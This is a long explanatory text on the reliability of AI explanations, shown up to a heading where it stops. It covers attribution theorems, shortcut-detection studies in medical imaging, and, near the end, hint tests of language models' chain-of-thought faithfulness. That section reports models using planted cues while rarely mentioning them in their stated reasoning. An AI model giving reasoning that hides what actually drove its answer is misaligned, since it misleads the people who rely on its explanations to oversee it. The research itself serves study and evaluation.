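Grote and colleagues report two philosophical proposals that bear on this problem. In one, Watson (2022) explores how the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of severe testing could guide tests of explanation methods. For Mayo, passing a test supports a claim only if the claim would probably have failed the test had it been false. Randomising the weights is not a severe test of faithfulness, because many unfaithful methods would pass it.

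The hospital could design a stricter test for its own question. Its engineers could train one model on X-rays whose tags predict the diagnosis and another on X-rays with tags placed at random. They could then erase the tags to confirm that only the first model uses them. An explanation method that always highlights the lungs would fail on the first model, and one that always highlights the tag would fail on the second. Passing would be evidence that the method detects reliance on printed tags in models of this type, but not that it detects other shortcuts.

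Fleisher (2022) defends explanations as idealisations, simplifications that are strictly false but useful, like the frictionless planes of physics. This answers an objection Leblanc takes from earlier critics, that explanations must be wrong because a completely faithful one would be identical to the model. A list of six words leaves out the small contributions of hundreds of others, but it can still show that a classifier relies on the word "Posting".

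Yet a list that left out "Posting" would also be a simplification, and a harmful one. Grote and colleagues observe that Fleisher does not say how to tell whether an idealisation succeeds. Sullivan, whom they also discuss, argues that how much an unreliable explanation matters depends partly on the stakes. On that view, an omission that is acceptable when explaining a film recommendation may be unacceptable when explaining a diagnosis.

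## What attribution scores cannot establish

Suppose the hospital's explanation method passes every test of faithfulness, and the engineers state their baseline and compute the scores exactly. They can still draw the wrong conclusion from those scores about how the model will behave. In a paper that first circulated in 2022 and appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024, Bilodeau and colleagues proved how badly this inference can fail.

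Their theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline to the input. It is linear if adding two models' outputs adds their scores, and doubling a model's output doubles its scores. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

### Guessing from a score

The engineers might want to know whether a small change in one feature would change the output. The brightness of an X-ray film, for example, varies slightly between machines, so a model that reacts strongly to small differences in brightness may do badly at another hospital. A rejected loan applicant has a similar question about whether earning slightly more would have helped.

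To answer from the scores, the engineers need a rule, such as "yes if the score is above 0.1, otherwise no". Like a medical test, the rule has two success rates. Its sensitivity is how often it answers yes when the output does change, and its specificity is how often it answers no when the output does not. Bilodeau and colleagues consider the rates that a rule can guarantee, which are the lowest it reaches for any model in the class under consideration. For every rule that uses only the scores of a complete and linear method,

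$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A rule that guarantees 90 per cent sensitivity can therefore guarantee at most 10 per cent specificity. Someone who ignored the scores and answered yes at random nine times out of ten would achieve the same rates.

We can see why using models with a single feature $x$. If the baseline is 0 and the actual input is 1, completeness requires the score to be $f(1) - f(0)$.

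| Model $f(x)$ | Score at $x = 1$ | Output near $x = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | Rises with slope 1 |
| $\min(2x, 1)$ | 1 | Flat |
| $1 - \lvert 2x - 1 \rvert$ | 0 | Falls with slope $-2$ |
| 0 | 0 | Flat |

The second model's output rises until $x$ reaches one half and then stays at 1. Its feature gets the full score of 1, although changing the feature slightly has no effect. The third model's output rises to 1 and comes back down, so it is the same at the input as at the baseline. Its feature scores 0, although the output is steeper at the input than in any other row.

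For these models, the theorem follows from the first two rows. Both models have a score of 1, so a rule must treat them alike. If the rule, which may be random, returns yes with probability $p$ when the score is 1, it is correct for the first model with probability $p$ and for the second with probability $1 - p$. Its guaranteed sensitivity is therefore at most $p$ and its guaranteed specificity at most $1 - p$, so they add up to at most 1.

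Even when a model has many features, attribution scores cannot establish how it behaves away from the baseline and the input. If a model adds up separate functions of single features, SHAP and Integrated Gradients give each feature a score equal to the change in its function between those two points. Replacing the function for brightness, for example, with one that matches it at both points but differs everywhere else would not change any score.

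The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it. In every row of the table, the gradient gives the right answer for very small changes. Integrated Gradients was meant to fix gradients that drop to zero where the output has levelled off, but zero is the correct answer there for an engineer who wants to know about small changes.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies only to classes of models rich enough to contain such pairs. Neural networks easily meet this condition because their outputs can curve between the baseline and the input. Linear models don't meet it. If $f(x) = ax + c$, the score is $a$ times the distance from the baseline, so anyone who knows that distance can use the score to calculate exactly how the output responds to a small change in the input.

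The theorem also requires the baseline to lie outside the range of small changes that the question is about. With a baseline of 0.9 instead of 0, the second model in the table scores 0 and the third scores $-0.2$, which correctly separates the flat model from the steep one. For the same reason, the theorem does not undermine the simplest check for a printed tag. If the baseline is the same X-ray with the tag erased, the tag's score is the effect of erasing it, so the check is an intervention. The problem arises when the baseline is distant, such as a black image, and the question is about small changes to the actual X-ray.

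The theorem only rules out a guarantee that is based on the scores alone and covers every model in the class, including ones that no training procedure would produce. A hospital has one particular model, and the rule may well give the right answer for it. Knowing more about the model, for instance that its output changes smoothly, could also rule out one member of each misleading pair.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients both satisfy the two requirements in the theorem, but Bilodeau and colleagues proved that satisfying them doesn't let anyone infer how the model behaves near the input. Sarpong and Commey misreport this result as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, so that disagreement between methods is unavoidable.

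### Average cases and trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also studied an average case to find out whether only contrived models cause the problem. In a simple family of polynomial models, the score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. The proof assumes that the baseline averages zero, but the formal statement of the result omits this condition.

A score can have the wrong sign even when the model is ordinary. Take $f(x) = 3x - 2x^2$, again with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so the score is $+1$. But the curve peaks at $x = 0.75$ and its slope at $x = 1$ is $-1$, so a small increase in the feature would lower the output despite the positive score. Many medical risks have a similar curve, with a best or worst value somewhere in the middle. A figure such as one quarter still depends on which models one averages over,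 and would be zero for a class of straight lines.

The experiments therefore matter more to someone with a real model. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of several tabular and image datasets, and measured how well they could answer questions of this kind using different attribution methods. Whether the answers were better than guessing depended on the method and the data. So the worst case does not apply to every trained network, but a hospital cannot assume that its own network is one of the easier ones. To find out, it would have to check some of the answers against the network's actual behaviour, which requires another method.

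### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that other method. The engineers first decide which changes to the input count as small and how large a change in the output would matter. Then they run the model on many inputs within that range and look at the outputs. The third model in the table has a score of 0, but its outputs at 0.95 and 1.05 are 0.1 and $-0.1$, so two runs are enough to show that its output changes with the input.

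Two runs are not always enough. The output might rise and fall between the points the engineers tried, and in a model with many features, the effect of brightness may depend on the values of the others. For a model with ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that the check needs about 20,000 queries. A model that takes a thousandth of a second per input would need only 20 seconds, but the check could be difficult if a company charges for each query or limits their number. An X-ray of 100 by 100 pixels has a thousand times as many features. Even if the number of queries grew only in proportion, testing every pixel would take 20 million, so the engineers would have to group pixels into larger units or test only the features they suspect.

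Attribution scores may still be useful for deciding where to look. In the horse pictures, the heatmap drew attention to the corner with the copyright tag, and editing the pictures then established the tag's effect. The theorem doesn't rule out this use, as long as nobody takes a low score as proof that a feature is harmless.

### Equally accurate models with different scores

An attribution score also describes only the model it was computed for. This matters because a training procedure can produce many models that are about equally accurate on held-out data, and those models are likely to work differently because of correlated features.

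Suppose half of a clinic's X-rays show both a lesion $L$ and a printed tag $T$, and the other half show neither. One trained model computes $0.1 + 0.8T$ and another computes $0.1 + 0.8L$. Both give the same output for every X-ray the clinic has taken. For an X-ray with both features, compared with a baseline that has neither, the first model's correct Shapley values are 0.8 for the tag and 0 for the lesion, and the second model's are the reverse.

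Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, found a milder version of this in five small neural networks. They generated 1,000 data points with four features, two of which, $x_1$ and $x_2$, had a correlation of 0.75 and were interchangeable in the formula that produced the target values. All five networks were accurate, with typical errors between 0.47 and 0.62 on a target whose standard deviation was 4.91. At a point where $x_1$ and $x_2$ had the same value, $x_2$ had the larger Shapley value in four networks and $x_1$ had the larger one in the other, which was the second most accurate of the five. A researcher who had trained only one network would have reported a difference in importance that did not exist in the data.

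Correlation can even reverse the sign of a score. Brunet, Anderson and Zemel, in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, a paper from the 2022 NeurIPS conference, worked out when this happens in linear regression. There the Shapley value of a feature is its weight times its value, so the score changes sign exactly when the weight does. Suppose that one accepts any model whose mean squared error is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. For two features with mean zero, variance one and correlation $\rho$, and with no penalty on large weights, the weight of feature $k$ can then lie anywhere in the range

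$$\theta_k^* \pm \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1 - \rho^2}},$$

where $\theta_k^*$ is its weight in the best model. If the best weight is 0.2 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, uncorrelated features allow weights from 0.1 to 0.3, all of them positive. At a correlation of 0.95, the range runs from about $-0.12$ to 0.52. Two lenders with almost equally good models could then give the same applicant opposite accounts of whether a feature counted for or against the loan.

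Checking whether models agree in their predictions does not reveal whether their explanations agree. Brunet and colleagues trained 200 neural networks on artificial data with two features, changing only the random seed, and kept the best 3 per cent, whose validation accuracies ranged from 93.3 to 93.6 per cent. At some points, these networks made nearly the same prediction, but their gradients pointed in very different directions. The explanation depends on how the prediction changes around the input, and this can differ between networks that make the same prediction at the input itself. Brunet and colleagues also found inconsistent and sometimes contradictory explanations on three datasets for assessing insurance and credit risks.

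Medical networks show similar variation. *Signal or noise?*, a study of attribution methods for electrocardiograms, compared networks trained on the same heart recordings with different random seeds. All of them performed well, but their attribution maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. The average was 0.57 for recognising a normal heart rhythm, a simple task for which few parts of the recording should matter. The study relies on the principle that models which compute the same function should get the same attributions. But networks that perform equally well can compute different functions, so the low correlation may reflect real differences between the networks as well as noise in the methods.

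The same study raises a problem that would remain even if all the maps were identical. A map shows a location, but the model's reason may be any of several properties found there. If a map highlights the T wave, a bump late in each heartbeat's trace, a cardiologist could take the reason to be the wave's height, its shape or the interval that ends with it.

### When the variation matters

How much this variation matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. A scientist who wants to learn which genes influence a disease cannot do so from a single model if an equally good model supports a different conclusion. *But Are You Sure?* makes this point about genomics and materials discovery, where explaining one of several near-optimal models may reveal little about the process that generated the data.

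The hospital, by contrast, wants to know about the particular model it will use. If one copy relies on the tag and another on the lesion, the explanations of their predictions should differ.

This distinction also affects the proposed remedies, most of which combine many models. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) reports that explanations agree more closely when each one describes an ensemble, a group of models that makes predictions together. If the hospital uses the whole ensemble, explaining the ensemble makes sense. But averaging the explanations of many models and then using only one model could hide the fault the hospital is looking for. Suppose that 13 of 25 copies rely entirely on the lesion and 12 entirely on the tag. The average explanation gives the tag a little less than half the credit, whichever copy the hospital installs.

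Laberge and colleagues propose a more cautious summary, which keeps only the statements on which all sufficiently accurate models agree. In their example, every network ranked both $x_1$ and $x_2$ above the other two features, so the summary keeps that statement but leaves the order of $x_1$ and $x_2$ open. Averaging the five networks would have put $x_2$ first, with a score of 4.65 against 3.90 for $x_1$. Their method can search the full set of accurate models for additive regression, kernel ridge regression and random forests, but not for deep networks.

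It is uncertain how common such instability is in practice. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint, the independent researchers Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) report it for 68 per cent of 77 public datasets and consider this an underestimate. Their abstract claims only "attribution instability" for these datasets, but their introduction makes the much stronger claim that retraining changes the most important feature. They also misstate the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that completeness and linearity "cannot coexist".

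In their theorem, Caraker and colleagues use "complete" in a different sense, to mean that a ranking puts every pair of features in order. If two models rank a pair in opposite orders, no single complete ranking can match both. This follows almost immediately from the definitions, as Caraker and colleagues acknowledge when they call the proof deliberately simple. The theorem does not prevent a hospital from obtaining a correct ranking for its own model. Laberge and Brunet's peer-reviewed results better support the claim that rankings of correlated features are fragile, although they don't include an estimate of how often this happens.

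### Useful features that carry no information alone

Even for a single model with stable scores, a high score does not establish that a feature is associated with the answer. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews work on suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the answer but help a model cancel out noise in other features. LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and relevance propagation can all give suppressor variables nonzero scores.

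Suppose that the brightness of the lung region on an X-ray is $L + E$, where $L$ comes from the lesion and $E$ from the exposure setting of the machine. The brightness of the empty margin is just $E$. If the staff choose exposure settings without regard to the disease, the margin alone reveals nothing about who is ill. Yet the best model subtracts it:

$$(L + E) - E = L.$$

For an X-ray with $L = 1$ and $E = 0.5$, and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives the lung region a score of 1.5 and the margin a score of $-0.5$. Both scores are faithful, since the model does use the margin. A radiologist who saw the margin highlighted in a heatmap would probably suspect a shortcut like the printed tag, and the engineers might retrain the model without it. The new model would have only $L + E$ as input, so it could mistake a healthy patient's underexposed X-ray, which comes out too bright,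 for one with a lesion. It would therefore be less reliable than the original at any hospital with different exposure settings.

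## Unknown shortcuts and the people who inspect

The hospital's engineers have known about the printed tag from the start, so they could erase it, choose a baseline without it or test it as a concept. A hospital that buys a finished model usually doesn't know whether the model has a fault. Such a hospital would benefit most from inspection, but its inspectors have to notice a shortcut that nobody has described to them.

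### Planted shortcuts

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) deliberately built faulty models to test whether explanations reveal such shortcuts. The models judged a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, graded arthritis from a knee X-ray, or recognised ten breeds of dog. For each task, the researchers altered the training images of a single class, such as the hands of children before puberty, by adding a hospital tag, adding vertical stripes or blurring the background. A network could then learn to recognise the class by the alteration.

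Training on altered images does not guarantee that a network uses the alteration, so the researchers tested whether it did. They took images that the network did not assign to the altered class, added the tag, and measured the share it now assigned to that class. They classed the network as faulty if the share was above 0.85, and as sound only if the share was below 0.1 for all three alterations and every class. This told them which networks relied on a shortcut before they computed any explanation.

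They then made heatmaps with four attribution methods and compared them using the structural similarity index, which measures how alike two images look and is 1 for identical images. They read values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. Three comparisons matter here:

- **Known shortcut:** the faulty network's heatmap for a tagged image, compared with an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag. A high value is good.
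- **Unknown shortcut:** the faulty and the sound network's heatmaps for an untagged image. A high value is bad, because the faulty network then looks normal.
- **False alarm:** the faulty and the sound network's heatmaps for a tagged image. A high value is bad, because the sound network then looks faulty.

For the hand X-rays, the average values were as follows. SmoothGrad averages the gradients for many noisy copies of an image.

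| Shortcut and comparison | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, unknown | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur, known | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, unknown | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

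All four methods highlighted the tag when a faulty network received a tagged image. But they also tended to highlight it for sound networks, whose heatmaps had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 with the ideal heatmap of a network that relies on the tag. An inspector who sees the tag highlighted therefore cannot conclude that the network uses it. Sharp edges may be part of the cause, since guided backpropagation, whose heatmaps resemble the output of an edge detector, had the highest values for both known tags and false alarms.

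The results for unknown shortcuts are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps do not reveal an unknown tag, but on their scale, values of 0.35 to 0.39 mean that the faulty and sound networks' heatmaps looked rather different. This difference is little help to an inspector, who has no sound copy of the network for comparison. Sound networks can also differ from one another, as the electrocardiogram networks with different random seeds did. To interpret a value of 0.37, one would need to know how similar the heatmaps of two sound networks are.

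The researchers also tried concept tests (TCAV) and influence functions. Concept tests detected the tag and the stripes, with fewer false alarms than heatmaps, but only when the researchers tested for those concepts by name. They missed the blur even when the researchers tested for it by name. When the researchers tested only medical concepts, such as the finger joints and the wrist, the scores of faulty and sound networks did not differ significantly.

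Influence functions returned more tagged training images for a faulty network when the test image was also tagged. However, an inspector who did not know about the tag could find the results reassuring. One quality measure for this method is the share of influential training images in the same class as the test image. This share rose for faulty networks, presumably because every tagged training image belonged to the same class.

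### Why an untagged image hides the tag

The earlier model of a lesion and a tag shows why the choice of image matters. Its output is 0.3 for an X-ray with only the lesion and 0.1 for a baseline with neither. The lesion's Shapley value is therefore 0.2 and the tag's is 0, the same as for a model that ignores tags. These scores are correct, because a tag missing from both the X-ray and the baseline cannot explain the difference between their outputs.

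The missing tag still matters, because the output would be 0.9 if it were there. Using an X-ray with a tag but no lesion as the baseline would reveal this, since the lesion would then score 0.35 and the missing tag $-0.45$. But only an engineer who already suspected the tag would choose that baseline. Gradients don't solve the problem either. For this X-ray, the gradient for the tag is 0.6, but a real network receives pixels, and its gradients measure the effect of changing each pixel very slightly, not the effect of printing a tag.

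An inspector may still find a tagged image by chance. Held-out images from the original source contain the shortcut, which is how researchers found the copyright tag on the horse pictures. About a fifth of those pictures had the tag, so the chance that ten random ones include none is $0.8^{10}$, or 11 per cent. If only one picture in a hundred had it, the chance would be 90 per cent. The inspector also needs to request an explanation for the right class, because a heatmap for "late puberty" might not highlight a tag that counts towards "before puberty". A second hospital that inspects the model with its own untagged X-rays cannot see the tag, though it can measure the model's accuracy on them.

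Blur poses another problem because it is present in the inspector's images but has no particular location. It is a lack of fine detail, which is a relation between neighbouring pixels across the whole background. An ideal heatmap would highlight all of the background, and the inspector would still have to realise that the network was using its smoothness and not something in it. The actual heatmaps did not highlight the whole background, and their similarity to the ideal one was at most 0.35 in any of the three tasks.

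A method called ACE looks for concepts automatically, so people don't have to name them. It cuts images into segments, groups similar segments and tests each group as a concept. When Adebayo and colleagues tried this kind of segmentation on their altered images, it isolated the tag in only 25 per cent of examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

### A study with 200 participants

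Similarity between heatmaps is only a stand-in for what people notice, so Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 people to assess dog breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine learning model before, and about a quarter had no familiarity with machine learning. Participants saw the model's predictions, either alone (the control) or with one type of explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned a randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts and did not warn the rest. The table gives the median ratings.

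| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept tests | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None (control) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who received the warning and used concept tests rejected the faulty model, with a median below the midpoint of 3. The paper concludes that none of the methods worked for people who received no warning.

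This conclusion is right about rejection, but the explanations had some effect. Without a warning, participants gave the faulty model a median of 4 when they saw only its predictions and 3 when they also saw explanations, and the paper marks these lower ratings as statistically significant. Those who saw influential training images rated the sound model just as low, so these images seem to have made them more sceptical in general. Those who saw heatmaps or concept tests still gave the sound model a median of 4. They may have sensed that something was wrong with the faulty model, but not strongly enough to reject it. A median on a five-point scale is too coarse to show whether they did.

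In the control group, the warning was associated with a lower median for the sound model (3 instead of 4), while the median for the faulty model stayed at 4. People who know that a fault is possible but have no useful evidence may suspect the wrong model.

The husky experiment was more encouraging, but its participants had all studied machine learning, the snow was easy to see, and the researchers had asked them how the classifier told the animals apart.

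### Can a trained network find what people miss?

Later the same year, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argued that some explanations can reveal unknown shortcuts after all. They replaced the human inspector with a second neural network. For each planted shortcut, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models and computed explanations of their predictions. They trained the second network to distinguish faulty models from sound ones using the explanations from 70 of each, then tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 models. Its accuracy on this test is the Explainer Divergence Score, and guessing would give 0.5.

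The idea comes from information theory. If the second network is as good as possible, its average error, measured in bits, is

$$1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P_{\text{faulty}}, P_{\text{sound}}),$$

where $P_{\text{faulty}}$ and $P_{\text{sound}}$ are the distributions of explanations from the two kinds of model. The Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. In practice, the second network was rarely accurate enough for this equation to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues report its accuracy instead.

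Cardozo and colleagues used simple computer-generated shapes and added a small square, a stripe or image-wide noise as the shortcut. Heatmaps from Integrated Gradients scored 0.72 to 0.83 on flat shapes and 0.99 to 1.00 on three-dimensional ones. Across the two datasets, influential training images scored 0.68 to 0.89 and a concept method scored 0.57 to 0.74. On the three-dimensional shapes, heatmaps revealed the fault even for images that neither contained the shortcut nor belonged to the class associated with it, with scores of at least 0.98. The researchers could see nothing in these heatmaps that would alert a person.

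They also criticise the earlier similarity measures. When they replaced the heatmaps with pure noise, the measure for known shortcuts was still 0.965, compared with 1.000 for ideal heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues, however, had found almost no similarity between random images. The similarity index evidently depends on the kind of image, so the same scale of weak, moderate and high cannot be used for every dataset.

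The two papers' findings are compatible because they measured different things. Adebayo and colleagues studied whether a fault is visible in the heatmaps and whether people reject the model. Cardozo and colleagues measured whether a trained network can extract information about the fault from the explanations. They never gave the network a description of the shortcut, but they trained it on 70 models with exactly that shortcut. A hospital has no such collection of models for a fault that nobody has thought of. It could build one for common shortcuts such as printed tags, but if it already suspects the tags, it would be simpler to add one to some X-rays and see whether the output changes.

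### Where a model looked and what it used there

When a heatmap highlights the right region, the inspector still has to guess what the model used there, as with the T wave in an electrocardiogram. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) criticises heatmaps in medicine for this reason. If a heatmap for "pneumonia" highlights the lower left lung, the model may have responded to a cloudy patch or to a fine grain that one make of X-ray machine leaves in the image.

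A radiologist who sees the highlighted lung will probably think of the cloudy patch, because that is what radiologists look for. The radiologist fills in what the heatmap leaves out, usually in the model's favour if the region makes medical sense. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* describes a similar worry by Babic and colleagues, who call the result "ersatz understanding", a false impression of understanding the model better.

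Engineers can sometimes fill this gap by changing only one property of the region. For example, they could smooth away the grain, keep the cloudy patch, and see whether the prediction changes. But they have to think of the grain first, and networks use some features that people cannot perceive.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether image explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. The researchers showed nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure to hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states (The Hospitalist). They randomly assigned 226 clinicians to AI predictions with explanations and 231 to AI predictions without. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Two cases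 had no AI prediction, to measure how accurate the clinicians were on their own (HealthDay, 2023).

Compared with this baseline, clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw a standard model's predictions and explanations. It fell by 11.3 points when they saw a systematically biased model's predictions, and Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations did not reduce this harm.

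These clinicians were diagnosing patients from written cases, which lack much of what a doctor learns at the bedside. Someone whose only job was to look for faults in the model might have noticed more. But hospitals often rely on clinicians to catch a model's errors during ordinary work, and the study did test whether they could.

Explanations may also add little when the model is good. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans under three conditions in turn. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent without AI, 87.7 per cent with AI predictions, and 88.5 per cent with predictions and SmoothGrad heatmaps. The last increase was not statistically significant. This study was one of only eight (15.7 per cent) that the review rated as having a low risk of bias.

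### Automating the search

If inspectors overlook shortcuts they don't expect, a program could suggest shortcuts to check. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) does this for text classifiers. A large language model reads training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns, each written as a short rule that a computer can apply to any text. The program keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. To test whether the classifier uses a pattern, the program has a language model remove it from texts while preserving the correct label, then measures how far the classifier's probability for the associated label falls.

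Ravuru and Srivastava applied the method to two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Of ten candidate shortcuts, the edits confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Neither classifier relied on the candidate that combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although the odds of a contradiction in the data were ten times as high when this pattern was present. A strong association in the training data is therefore a reason to test for a shortcut, but does not show that the model uses one.

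On film reviews, the edits confirmed none of the 13 testable patterns as shortcuts. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, because the patterns were words of praise or blame, which such a classifier should use. Retraining BERT to rely less on the confirmed shortcuts raised its accuracy from about 52 to 65 per cent on a test set designed to defeat such shortcuts, which is further evidence that they mattered.

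The method can find only shortcuts that can be written as rules, which excludes style and topic. An edit may also change other properties of the text, and removing several patterns at once can exaggerate the effect of each. In an audit of 100 edits, 94 preserved the correct label. Researchers already knew the shortcuts in the sentence task well, and the training data of the language model that proposed them may have described them. Rediscovering them is therefore weaker evidence that the method would find a new one.

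Sound recordings have no words to write rules about, so *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) turns explanations into words. The method identifies the moments in a recording that most influence the classifier and silences the rest. Six audio-language models describe what remains, and a language model extracts descriptions that recur within a class. The method keeps a description if at least three of the six models support it.

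To test this, the researchers trained classifiers on recordings in which, for example, applause always occurred with laughter. Four of the five classifiers did significantly worse when the accompanying sound was missing, so they had learned the shortcut. The program identified three of the four shortcuts: laughter for applause, male speech for cars, and speaking for liquids. The fourth was wind for birds, but the program found only "continuous sound". It identified no planted shortcut for a classifier that had not learned one.

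A person still has to decide which descriptions point to a fault. The program also reported "explosion" for a sound classifier that recognised applause, apparently because the audio-language models misidentified dense clapping. It reported "sneezing" for a small dog's high-pitched voice. An auditor who did not know the planted shortcuts could have spent time investigating these descriptions. The method also needs recordings that contain the shortcut and audio-language models that can recognise it.

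For images, a shortcut may appear in different places in different pictures, which an average heatmap would hide. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, therefore sort images into groups with similar shortcut regions. They compare heatmaps from three models: the one under inspection, a reference model trained on balanced data, and a model trained to predict a suspected attribute, such as a person's sex. For each image, they rank the regions by their score in each heatmap. They then subtract from the first and third rankings whatever the reference model's ranking predicts, and correlate the remainders $r_{\text{inspected}}$ and $r_{\text{attribute}}$:

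$$\rho = \mathrm{corr}\big(r_{\text{inspected}},\, r_{\text{attribute}}\big).$$

A high $\rho$ means that the inspected model and the attribute model emphasise the same regions, and that the reference model does not account for this overlap. The regions that contribute most to $\rho$ are the suspected location of the shortcut.

In one experiment, a model learned to identify hair colour from faces that included 4,500 blond women but only 500 blond men. Of the ten most typical images in one group, nine showed men and eight showed blond people, and the model mislabelled nine of the ten. Across five datasets, high-risk groups contained a larger share of the errors than random selections of the same size, so an inspector can use the groups to find the images most worth examining.

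The evidence that the regions contain the shortcuts is mixed. If they do, and the model can do without the shortcuts, masking the regions should narrow the gap in accuracy between the best and worst subgroups. With the group maps, masking widened the gap in seven of ten combinations of dataset and network. However, the unfamiliar look of masked images may itself have caused errors. Reducing the influence of the suspected regions inside the network, while increasing that of regions relevant to the task, narrowed the average gap in all ten combinations, by 0.1 to 12.8 percentage points. Achara and colleagues caution against treating their maps as proof of what causes a prediction. Some shortcuts, such as the staining of tissue samples, are also spread over the whole image and hard to isolate.

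Their method also requires someone to name a suspected attribute at the start, label images with it and assemble balanced data for the reference model. Achara and colleagues suggest first running a program that finds groups of images with many errors, and using those groups to propose attributes. The hospital would then depend on that program, and on people's interpretation of its results, to discover a shortcut nobody had suspected.

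## Language models: written reasoning and internal mechanisms

### The limits of input attribution

Suppose the hospital buys a large language model that reads patients' notes and advises whether to admit them. The notes of a pneumonia patient mention asthma, and the model advises sending the patient home. Attribution scores might show that the word "asthma" strongly affected the advice, but not why. The model may have learned the old pattern that asthma patients die of pneumonia less often, or it may have misread the sentence as ruling asthma out. The word matters in both cases. The two cases differ in what the model has learned and how it applies this to the word, neither of which is in the notes.

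A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, predicting each token from all the text so far. An attribution method explains one such prediction. If the notes have 2,000 words and the answer has 300, scoring every input word for every output word gives 600,000 scores. Many of these would explain only trivial predictions, such as a comma.

The tasks are also open-ended. The same model may summarise notes and draft letters, so an inspector cannot list the features it ought to use for every request, as they could for a pneumonia classifier. Grote and colleagues add that when a model has trained on much of the internet, it is hard to say which data are new to it, so held-out accuracy is also less meaningful.

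Researchers therefore look for a language model's reasons in the text it writes before answering and in the activity inside its network.

### The hint test

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. For example, a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 cm may first work out that the longest side is 13 cm, then add the three sides to get 30 cm. Reasoning models are language models trained to do this at length. The model uses the chain of thought to predict its answer, so the text is part of the computation, unlike a heatmap. But the model also uses the question and what it has learned, so the answer may depend on things the text doesn't mention.

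Many researchers ignore this possibility. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 1,000 papers on chains of thought from 2024 and 2025. They estimate that 217 of the papers, including 14 of 35 medical papers, make central claims that depend on the chain of thought reflecting the model's actual reasoning. The estimate is rough because a language model sorted the papers from excerpts.

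The usual way to check a chain of thought is to plant a reason and see whether the text mentions it:

1. The researchers ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer.
2. They ask it again with a cue that favours a different option, such as a remark that a professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the model switches to that option, they conclude that the cue influenced it.
4. They read the reasoning in these cases and count how often it mentions the cue.

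Barez and colleagues describe an early test from 2023, in which Turpin and colleagues ordered the answer options in a prompt's example questions so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position for the next question. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent, and their explanations never mentioned the position. Even when their answer was wrong, the models gave detailed arguments for it.

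*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reported a similar test, in which reasoning models did somewhat better. The cue was a black square, which marked the correct option in the examples and a possibly wrong one in the final question. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the non-reasoning models, switched to the marked option, its text mentioned the square 3 per cent of the time. The rates for three reasoning models were 17, 25 and 35 per cent. Later in 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent.

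### Why the rates vary so much

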